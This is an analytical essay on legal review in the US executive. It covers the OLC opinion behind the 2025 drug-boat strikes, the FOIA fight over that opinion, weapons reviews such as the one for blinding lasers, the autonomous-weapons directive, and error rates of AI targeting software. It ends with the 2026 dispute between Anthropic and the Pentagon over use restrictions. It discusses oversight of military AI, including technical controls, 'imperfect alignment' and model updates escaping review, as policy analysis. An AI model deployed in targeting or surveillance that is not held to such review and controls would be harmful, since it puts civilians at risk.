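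Renan argues that legal review inside the executive has never been an external check on presidents, who have always shaped it to serve their own purposes. She therefore does not regard all this as a decline from a better past. She also argues that OLC is not always the best judge of a question that depends on the technical knowledge of another agency's lawyers. She proposes asking whether the institutions of review are durable, meaning whether presidents keep them when they become inconvenient. OLC's authority to settle legal disputes failed that test over Libya, and in 2004 it passed only after people threatened to resign.

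Her account leaves forum shopping hard to measure. A president who hears four honest views and picks the most persuasive has done nothing wrong, but from the outside he looks exactly like one who picks the most convenient. A pattern over many disputes is better evidence. If the president prefers different lawyers on different questions, and always sides with the permissive answer, persuasion is an unlikely explanation.

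### The strikes on alleged drug boats

On 25 July 2025 President Trump directed the Defense Department to use force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected drug boats, and the first strike followed on 2 September. The written opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is dated 5 September, three days after the first strike. *Opinion & Order* (2026), a ruling by the federal judge Engelmayer, sets out this sequence. By late September 2026 the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo Secret* (2026).

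In August 2025, before the first strike, the senior judge advocate at US Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for operations in Latin America, reportedly disagreed with the view that the strikes would be lawful. According to a November NBC News report, he warned that they could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose the troops who took part to prosecution, but more senior officials, including lawyers at OLC, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns with lawyers in the chain of command. NBC relied on anonymous sources, and no document confirming the objection has become public.

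The administration describes a much more orderly review. In October 2025 Charles Young, then a senior lawyer at the Pentagon, told a Senate committee that OLC's opinion came out of an interagency working group. He said the group included lawyers from the CIA, the State Department, the White House counsel's office, the Justice Department and the Pentagon general counsel's office, as well as judge advocates. Stein, Kaufman and colleagues (2026) cite his testimony in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, a brief for the civil liberties groups suing to obtain the opinion. They also cite Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who said that officials had described the group's decision as unanimous.

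How much the unanimity of six sets of lawyers proves depends on how the White House chose them. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of approving, all six would approve only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). If each had a 30 per cent chance, all six would approve less than once in a thousand times. So either the legal case was very strong or the lawyers were not deciding independently. The Washington Post, which Stein and colleagues quote, described the group as "restricted", and a restricted group can easily be unanimous if it leaves out lawyers who disagree.

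The legal case does not look very strong from outside, although outsiders have not seen all of it. Himes, after officials showed him the opinion, said OLC's theory is that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. He explained that such a conflict requires violence beyond what police can handle and an enemy organised rather like an army. Stein and colleagues reply that drug trafficking is a crime and not "protracted armed violence", and that the military may not kill civilians who take no direct part in fighting. The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025) reports that the opinion treats the cargo as the target, not the people on board. The administration may have intelligence that its critics lack, but better intelligence about a particular boat would not answer the objection that there is no war.

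The timing of OLC's opinion also makes it less likely that the opinion could have stopped the strikes. The written version came a month after Hegseth's order and three days after the first deaths, though the lawyers may well have given their answer orally much earlier, as OLC often does. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* cites a report by the journalist Charlie Savage that Trump had sidelined OLC for most of the year and appointed someone to lead it only in August, as preparations for the attacks grew. An office in that position would have had good reason to show that it could be useful.

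### An opinion that reassures the people who fire

Since the public cannot read OLC's opinion, its main audience has been inside the government. According to news reports cited by Stein and colleagues, the opinion includes an assurance that troops who take part in the strikes would not be exposed to prosecution. The interrogation memos gave the CIA similar protection, but this assurance covers soldiers, who have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders and can face a court martial for refusing legal ones. An officer worried about the strikes would otherwise have to weigh the risk of obeying an illegal order against the risk of refusing a legal one. Executive Functions argues that an OLC opinion largely removes this dilemma.

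Himes said that an officer who still has doubts can raise them with superiors, but the chain of command "bumps pretty quickly into those who have issued the OLC opinion". If NBC's report is right, the Southern Command lawyer could likewise appeal only to people who had already decided, and he had no allies of Mueller's rank whose departure would hurt the president.

The first strike shows how little an adviser may be able to do once an operation has begun. Two men survived it and stayed on the overturned hull for about 45 minutes while Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led the Joint Special Operations Command, asked his command's top lawyer whether he could lawfully attack again. Bradley then ordered a second strike, which killed them. In *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, Turse (2025) reports that her exact answer is unknown. An anonymous member of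 Congress told him that Bradley, in a classified briefing, said she had found a further strike lawful and that nobody in the room had objected.

The Pentagon's law of war manual calls it "dishonorable and inhumane" to attack people left helpless by shipwreck. Five people familiar with Bradley's briefings thought the men must have been signalling to the aircraft above them. An official who knew Bradley's thinking said Bradley had not seen their waving as a "two-arm surrender". That may explain why he didn't treat them as having surrendered, but the manual protects people left helpless by shipwreck whether or not they surrender.

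We can't fairly judge the lawyer without knowing what she said or what facts she had, but she was clearly working under pressure. She had less than an hour, the commander who asked her was the one who would act, and the department's civilian leadership had already approved the campaign. OLC had not yet signed its opinion. The consultation allowed the government to say truthfully that the admiral took legal advice before he decided, as a spokeswoman for Special Operations Command later did.

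### From advice to "working law"

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October 2025 and sued for it in December. The suit has depended on whether the opinion is still legal advice, which an agency can usually withhold, or has become "working law", the rules an agency actually applies. The exemption for advice does not cover working law, because Congress did not want agencies to govern by secret law.

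The government has insisted in court that the opinion was advice to the president. A May 2026 brief described it as written to inform his decision on "potential military action" (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). A week later, the Justice Department added that only four physical copies exist and that the Defense Department holds just one (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with how officials have defended the strikes. The White House press secretary mentioned the opinion when reporters asked about the killing of the two survivors. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that commanders were "rigorously following" it, according to *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026).

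On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes". The department therefore could not withhold it under the privileges for internal deliberations and for lawyers' advice to clients. Engelmayer did not order its release, because a third privilege, for communications with the president, might still cover the whole document. That privilege can lapse if officials circulate a document beyond the president's close advisers for other purposes. Engelmayer told the government to give him the opinion and to list everyone who had seen it.

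He also noticed that a secret opinion can govern people who have never read it. In a passage that ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes on drug traffickers* (2026) quotes, he wrote that a commander could follow the opinion's guidance if someone had passed on "its essential conclusions" by other means. Commanders who rely on such a summary cannot check the opinion's reasoning or see which facts it depends on, and they may not know whether the opinion contains limits that the summary left out.

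The government handed over the opinion but asked the judge to withdraw his demand for the list. It argued that sharing a document within the executive branch can never waive the president's privilege, and that making it report who had read the opinion would violate the separation of powers. On 27 October Engelmayer called both arguments "baseless" and refused. The docket in ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* shows that the government filed another declaration and brief on 10 November. The judge issued an order about that declaration a week later, and the government responded the next day. The public still had not seen the opinion when the ACLU filed a nine-page reply on 20 November (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*).

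The working-law ruling is consistent with the opinion either constraining the strikes or merely legitimating them. If the Defense Department treats the opinion as binding, then any limits in it are binding too, and commanders may be sparing some boats because of them. But members of Congress who have read the opinion disagree about what it does. Republican Senator Eric Schmitt said the strikes were "completely authorized". A senator whom the ACLU quotes said the opinion "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world". If that senator is right, following the opinion legitimates the strikes while forbidding almost nothing. The published evidence does not settle which description is right, but nobody in the administration has yet identified a proposed strike that the opinion prevented.

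OLC's December 2025 opinion on a proposed military operation in Venezuela offers a rough comparison from the same region. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, argues that it shows what happens when lawyers are motivated to "get to yes". He uses "bullshit" in the philosophers' sense of statements made without much concern for whether they are true. His is one critic's reading of a different opinion, but because OLC published that opinion, readers can test his argument against the text.

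### The dismissal of the top judge advocates

Hegseth had dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025, about six months before the first strike. Besides his remark about "roadblocks", he gave two reasons. He told reporters the officers were not well suited to give recommendations when lawful orders were given. On Fox News he said that a small, insulated group had been choosing its own successors, and that he wanted to open the posts to a wider range of candidates.

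These reasons have some merit. Elected leaders and their appointees are entitled to choose senior advisers, and a military lawyer who reads nonexistent restrictions into the law can get soldiers killed. Hegseth had made that complaint for years, drawing on his service in Iraq. But he did not identify any legally wrong advice from the dismissed officers. Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, saw the dismissals as a sign that the government planned to break the law and wanted nobody to slow it down.

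The boat strikes make her reading look more plausible than it did at the time, though they don't prove it. The three officers would not ordinarily have reviewed individual strikes, because lawyers at the operational commands do that. But they oversaw the training and careers of thousands of judge advocates, who could all see that the three had been dismissed. If the Southern Command lawyer dissented in August, the dismissals had not frightened everyone into silence. No one can know how many other lawyers, if any, had doubts but kept quiet.

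The dismissals also weakened military lawyers' threat to resign. Comey and Mueller had power in 2004 because Bush needed them to stay. A defence secretary who has publicly described senior lawyers as obstacles and already removed several loses little if another resigns, and he can choose a replacement who is more likely to approve.

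## Legal review of weapons and military AI

The dispute over the boat strikes was about whom the military may kill. Armed forces also ask their lawyers whether a new weapon would be lawful to use at all. Reviewers usually answer that question before anyone uses the weapon in combat, while engineers can still change the design and no president is waiting for an answer. These reviewers should therefore have a better chance of constraining a project than the lawyers had over Libya.

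### What reviewers have to ask

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state chooses its own reviewers and does not have to publish the result.

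The United States never joined the protocol, but the Defense Department has required its own reviews since 1974. In the 1980s, the top uniformed lawyer of the service that wanted a weapon had to review it during development and before acquisition. Later directives kept this requirement. However, a defense secretary can rewrite a directive, whereas no state can change Article 36 on its own.

Reviewers first check whether a specific rule bans the weapon for their own state. Britain has joined the treaty against cluster munitions, so a British reviewer must reject a new cluster bomb. The United States has not, so an American reviewer may approve the same bomb.

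If no specific ban applies, two general rules remain. The first forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Poison on a bullet breaks this rule because the bullet already puts the soldier out of the fight, and the poison only makes the wound worse. The second forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a lawful target. During the Second World War, Japan released thousands of bomb-carrying balloons that drifted across the Pacific on the wind, so nobody could direct them at a target such as a naval base. One killed a woman and five children at a picnic in Oregon.

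Reviewers apply these rules to the weapon's normal, intended use. A mortar crew can shell a crowded market, but the reviewer will approve the mortar if the army is buying it to shell trenches. If possible misuse were enough to fail a weapon, every rifle would fail, because a soldier can shoot a prisoner with one. Other rules cover the shelling of the market, and commanders and their lawyers have to apply them when deciding on an attack. A favourable weapons review is therefore weak evidence about how an army will use the weapon. The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a reviewer to attach conditions, such as a ban on firing a certain shell into towns, but these limit how the weapon is used only if commanders hear of them and obey them.

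More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but at most a few dozen are known to have a standing review procedure. Others may review weapons case by case without announcing it. Governments seldom publish the results, because a review describes a weapon's capabilities and is also legal advice. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a refusal rate, and hardly any refusals or redesigns are publicly documented. A strict reviewer whose engineers drop bad designs early would leave as little public evidence as a lax one. The American file on laser weapons, which the lawyers approved, is unusually full.

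### Blinding lasers

A laser meant to disable a tank's sights can also permanently blind a person, because the eye focuses visible laser light onto a tiny spot on the retina, multiplying its intensity about 100,000 times. On 29 September 1988 Major General Hugh Overholt, the Army's judge advocate general, signed a memo concluding that soldiers could lawfully use lasers against people, even to blind them. Navy and Air Force lawyers agreed. The memo, which the International Committee of the Red Cross later reprinted as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), shows that the lawyers were settling the general question in advance rather than reviewing a particular weapon.

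No treaty banned lasers, so their legality depended on whether they caused unnecessary suffering, a term with no agreed definition. W. Hays Parks, who drafted the memo, considered a laser injury more humane than injuries from shell fragments, mines and bullets, which also blind soldiers and often kill them. US disability tables treated blindness as no worse than other permanent disabilities. Parks also thought a ban would be contradictory, because it would forbid aiming a laser at a soldier walking ten metres from a tank, while a laser rangefinder aimed at the tank could lawfully blind soldiers riding on it.

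The comparison with other wounds is the weak part of this reasoning. Fragments blind some of the soldiers they hit, while a laser designed to blind could do so to most of them. If a new weapon passes review whenever ordinary weapons sometimes cause the same injury, very few weapons can fail. The point about the tank is cleverer, but the memo accepts that designers may not alter a weapon solely to increase suffering, so a weapon's purpose already mattered in law.

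Parks also noted that Sweden and a few other states had proposed limits on laser weapons and won little support. He took this as an acknowledgement that the weapons were legal, because "were such use illegal per se, no further regulation would be necessary". But states often write treaties to settle doubts about what existing law requires. The failed proposals show at most that governments disagreed or didn't care enough to adopt limits.

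By 1995 the Army had a weapon to which this reasoning applied, the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System, which could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a 1994 Army legal memo classed it as a device against enemy optics with "an ancillary antipersonnel effect". The Army's lawyers wrote that even a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect it. Human Rights Watch answered that if the target were looking through binoculars, the laser would leave intact the lenses, which would concentrate the beam on his eye.

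The campaigners had obtained the 1994 memo under freedom-of-information law. They cited it in May 1995 to show the public what the weapon could do, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The approval had made the laser easier to defend inside the Army, but it also helped the laser's opponents once they could read it. That month the ICRC declared that blinding as a method of warfare already broke international law. It had never before publicly condemned a specific method of warfare in this way, according to Carnahan's *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*.

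On 31 August 1995 the Defense Department awarded a $16.8 million contract for the rifle laser, including fifty prototypes. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that officials had chosen "unenhanced" to save the rifle laser, since a soldier with binoculars has enhanced vision. Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* records that on 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted a treaty protocol against blinding lasers. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser that month, after the Army had spent $23 million on it.

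It is unclear whether the new rules led to the laser's cancellation. The protocol forbids laser weapons designed to permanently blind the naked eye, even if that is only one of their combat functions, which is stricter than the "solely" in the Army's memo. But it exempts blinding that happens as a side effect of attacking optical equipment, and the Army said its laser was meant to attack such equipment. In The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, a Pentagon spokesman said the weapon was cancelled because it had little real value and its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, an Army project manager blamed the public stigma attached to laser weapons.

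Both explanations may be right, because stigma is enough to stop a weapon the military hardly wants. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding one. When President Clinton asked the Senate to approve the protocol, he wrote that American forces did not need blinding lasers. So the case doesn't show that policy or a treaty would stop a weapon generals thought essential.

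The ban on blinding lasers still mattered. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) calls it the first in more than a century to forbid a specific weapon before armies had deployed it widely. By 1998 the Pentagon had cancelled several laser programmes, though Human Rights Watch (1998) worried that the Pentagon was adapting others as "dazzlers", which are meant to blind only temporarily.

Parks's defenders can fairly say that he answered the question he faced. A lawyer who invents a ban because a weapon is horrible has misread the law, and policymakers were free to be stricter, as Perry was. But this defence of the lawyers does not justify relying on legal review alone. For seven years sponsors could cite the memo to anyone who objected that blinding people was illegal, and the pressure to stop came from campaigners, members of Congress and other governments.

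### Who approves autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so American reviewers again have only the general rules to apply. The Defense Department added its own policy in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A missile fired at a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because its operator has chosen a type of target rather than a specific group.

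The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the required judgment can be about when and where to use the weapon, without manual control over each shot. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That phrase sounds stricter but is also open to interpretation.

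Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions need senior approval twice.

| Stage | Who must approve | Legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Preliminary |
| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Full |

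All three officials have to agree at each stage, so a sponsor can't pick the most obliging one. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended. None of them signs as a lawyer, but the department's general counsel coordinates on the legal review and has a representative in the working group that supports them. The three officials must verify that lawyers have completed a review, while a separate paragraph requires the services to support only weapons consistent with the law.

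Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment;
- similar supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

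These weapons still need an ordinary legal review. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who would otherwise conduct it. The services must still obtain a separate legal review. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver. The department must also report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

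The public knows very little about how officials have used these powers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through the process. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

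Fear of the directive may have stopped more projects than refusals did. A former official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons. If some of them dropped proposals for that reason, the policy constrained them because they misunderstood it, and it may have blocked good projects as readily as bad ones. The 2023 version added a flow chart to clarify the process. Experts told Breaking Defense that the new version imposed no major new limits, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks.

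### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, but it also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what would protect them if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force.

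No updated directive was publicly known by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text was still the latest that outsiders could read. The department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but that notice need not be public.

Sponsors have meanwhile become more powerful. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Its planners want it partly operating by 1 October 2027, with acquisition powers like those of a military service (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Reviewers would then face one large sponsor with a deadline instead of several smaller sponsors.

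The argument over how to define an autonomous weapon is about what has to go through senior review. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande say that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although software increasingly decides what the drone will attack. They want the definition to cover any "agent", including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They say the directive would then cover anything whose actions can lead to a kill, but their definition would leave out software that only recommends a target for an officer to approve.

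Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a smaller update. He points out that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy. The directive classifies a weapon partly by how the department intends to use it, so two identical drones could be classified differently if one unit promised to choose every target itself. The sponsor can avoid senior review by describing the plan differently. Commanders need approval to use the weapon autonomously later, but a software setting is much easier to change in a war than a missile's hardware.

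### Reviewing software that recommends targets

Suppose an army wants software that searches drone video for mobile missile launchers. The software recommends vehicles to strike, an officer accepts or rejects each recommendation, and an aircraft fires a missile at each vehicle the officer approves.

The reviewer first has to decide whether the software is a weapon. The sponsor may call it an intelligence tool, which would put it outside the directive. If the reviewer instead treats the software, the officer and the aircraft as one weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous, because the directive's definition includes weapons that point out and rank possible targets for an operator. The system then needs a legal review and testing but no senior review.

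Software that identifies a particular truck as a missile launcher can affect who dies as much as a missile's guidance does, so the case for reviewing it is strong. The sponsor can argue that maps and binoculars also help soldiers choose targets, and nobody asks lawyers to approve every map, but a map doesn't identify the truck as a target. A state bound by Article 36 has a further reason to review the software, because choosing targets this way may be a new method of warfare even if the software isn't a weapon.

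No treaty bans software that helps an army choose missile targets, and any unnecessary suffering would come from the missile. The main legal question is whether the army can direct its attacks at lawful targets when it uses the software, and the reviewer needs the software's error rates to answer it.

Suppose the software detects 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. In an area with 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, it correctly flags 90 launchers and wrongly flags 99 other vehicles (1 per cent of 9,900). The sponsor can truthfully report that the software classifies almost 99 per cent of vehicles correctly, yet more than half of the vehicles it flags are not launchers.

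| Setting | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 launchers among 10,000 vehicles | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 launchers, after an update | 95 | 198 | 32% |

The law sets no maximum error rate. The software could pass legal review even in the area with few launchers, because the officer can reject wrong recommendations. If he rejected 80 per cent of the wrong ones and kept every real launcher, about 82 per cent of the vehicles he approved would be launchers. If he approved every recommendation, more than half the missiles would hit something else.

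The reviewer should therefore count the officer's working conditions as part of the software's normal use. If the army plans to give him ten seconds for each vehicle, she should test the system at that speed, with tired officers. She could also limit her approval to areas where launchers are common and civilian lorries are rare. Such requirements would constrain the project far more than a general instruction to keep a human involved.

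Automated targeting can lead to more wrongful deaths even if it lowers the error rate, because the army may strike more often. A headquarters that approves 20 targets a day with 10 per cent wrong makes two mistakes a day. With software that halves the error rate and raises the number of targets to 200, it makes ten. Weapons reviewers who look only at accuracy would record this as an improvement. Supporters of these systems can still fairly ask how many mistakes officers make without them, and the US government has argued, in a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can be more accurate and cause fewer civilian casualties.

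### When the model changes after approval

A company can replace an AI model in an afternoon, whereas a missile may stay the same for years. Suppose an update raises the share of launchers the software detects from 90 to 95 per cent, but also raises the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags from 1 to 2 per cent. The company can advertise better detection, but in the area with few launchers, wrong recommendations double to 198 and only 32 per cent of all recommendations are correct.

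The directive requires a new review of an autonomous weapon that has already been through senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from what officials approved. It doesn't define how large a change must be to count as substantial. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when the sponsor's organisation asks. The targeting software never needed senior review, so the requirement for a new review doesn't cover it. Modifications to semi-autonomous weapons still need legal review, and the services have to test changes made after initial operational testing.

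A series of small updates could change the software greatly without triggering a new legal review. If each of ten updates raised the rate of wrong flags by a tenth of a percentage point, no single change would look important, but together they would double the rate from 1 to 2 per cent. The reviewer can prevent this by approving one version of the model and requiring the army to compare every later version with it on the same test videos. If the rate of wrong flags rose above a fixed limit, the approval would lapse until she had reviewed the model again.

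Trump's June memorandum could help with this, although it seems to have been prompted more by concern about companies switching off their products. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Each approval would be a natural time for a legal review. But the memorandum also calls for users to get the most advanced models "without delay", and reviewers who have to reassess a model every few weeks will feel pressure to rush.

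### Lawyers and civilian-harm staff in AI-assisted targeting

A weapons review leaves so much to the people who approve each strike that their number and the time they have matter. The United States already relies heavily on targeting software. Bondar and Mande report that in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme with its own place in the budget. The deputy secretary can also waive senior review of autonomous weapons.

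No public figures show how many lawyers or civilian-harm specialists check the recommendations of AI targeting systems. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) lists questions for legislators to put to the Defense Department about AI in targeting and the department's protections for civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the services' top judge advocates in February 2025. The next month, news reports described plans to close the Pentagon's office for reducing civilian harm and a related centre that Congress had written into law. Civilian-harm specialists help planners estimate how many civilians are near a target and learn from earlier mistakes.

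Even a modest number of target recommendations can overwhelm a small legal staff. If software produces 200 in a twelve-hour shift and two lawyers divide them equally, each lawyer has about seven minutes per target, without breaks. If it produces 2,000, each has about 43 seconds. Congress could learn a good deal by asking each headquarters how many recommendations it receives in a shift, how many people check them, and how many they reject. A low rejection rate could reflect accurate software rather than cursory review, so investigators would also need to recheck a sample of the approved targets.

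## Why a lawful deployment can still be dangerous

Targeting software that is wrong more often than right can still pass a weapons review, and the lawyer who approves it may have applied the law correctly. In that case, a tougher lawyer, or one who couldn't be fired, would have to approve it too.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. Lawyers conducting a legal review ask whether the law prohibits a proposed act.
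2. The law does not prohibit many of the serious risks that a new technology creates.
3. So a competent and honest legal review will approve some dangerous deployments.

How much legal review reduces danger depends on how far danger and illegality overlap. Suppose a company's product teams propose 100 deployments, of which 10 are dangerous and 20 are unlawful. A lawyer who never makes a mistake blocks the 20 and approves the other 80. If 8 of the dangerous deployments are also unlawful, only 2 get through, and the dangerous share falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If only 2 are also unlawful, 8 get through, and the share stays at 10 per cent even though the lawyer has blocked every unlawful deployment.

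In-house lawyers often do more than the argument assumes. They warn about lawsuits and bad publicity, and some will say plainly that a lawful plan is foolish. But a sponsor can treat that advice as one colleague's opinion, while a warning that the plan is illegal is much harder to ignore. So the argument depends mostly on whether the law leaves serious risks unaddressed.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

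In 2026 the US Defense Department and the AI developer Anthropic fought over the difference between lawful and safe use. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for anything the law allowed, but Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses even where they were lawful.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those terms were in force when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare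 and mass surveillance of Americans.

The department then made the term general policy. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as it now calls itself, issued an AI strategy ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. In it, the department told staff to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

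On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each exception.

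He argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without people. He did not rule out such weapons in the future, and he offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. Whether a model is reliable enough is an engineering judgement, and a lawyer does not settle it by finding that the weapon is lawful.

Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was about the law itself. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody could read them all. An analyst who spent an hour on each person would need about 500 working years to get through a million people. If software did it for a cent per person, the job would cost $10,000. Legislators had no need to forbid such analysis when it was too expensive to do.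 To the extent that such surveillance is legal, Amodei argued, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

Anthropic's two limits were not very clear. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports the company's lawsuit but notes that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. Cameras that match the face of everyone entering the Pentagon against images of known terrorists are also mass surveillance, and they are legal. He suspects that the limit on autonomous weapons rules out nothing the military currently wants to do, while the limit on surveillance probably rules out real work. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, neither limit had slowed the military's use of its models. If he was right, the limits had not yet constrained anything, though the department's insistence suggests that it wanted to keep the option of crossing them.

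### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of Hegseth announcing on 27 February that he was blacklisting Anthropic, the department reached an agreement with OpenAI. The contract, part of which appears in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allows the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the term that Anthropic had refused.

The contract also says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This adds little to the law, because the department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop.

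On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger language on surveillance, under which its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using the service. On paper the surveillance language goes further than the law, since buying the data is legal, and it may be the clearest concession the dispute produced.

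Government lawyers could still read the clause narrowly, because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, describes how officials have previously used "collecting" to mean only searching a database, so filling the database with millions of Americans' records did not count.

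OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It runs the models on its own cloud service with safety filters it designs, and its own security-cleared staff are involved. These controls could limit the department more than Anthropic's terms did, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or use technical controls to enforce its policy. But the published contract language does not specify whether OpenAI may block a use that the department's lawyers call lawful.

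The two sides also disagree about what happens if the rules change. OpenAI says its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, and the contract does cite the 2023 version of the weapons directive by date. The guest post argues that "all lawful purposes", the phrase in the opening clause, would normally mean lawful at the time of use. The disagreement is no longer hypothetical, because President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June.

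### Who should decide what the military may do with a product

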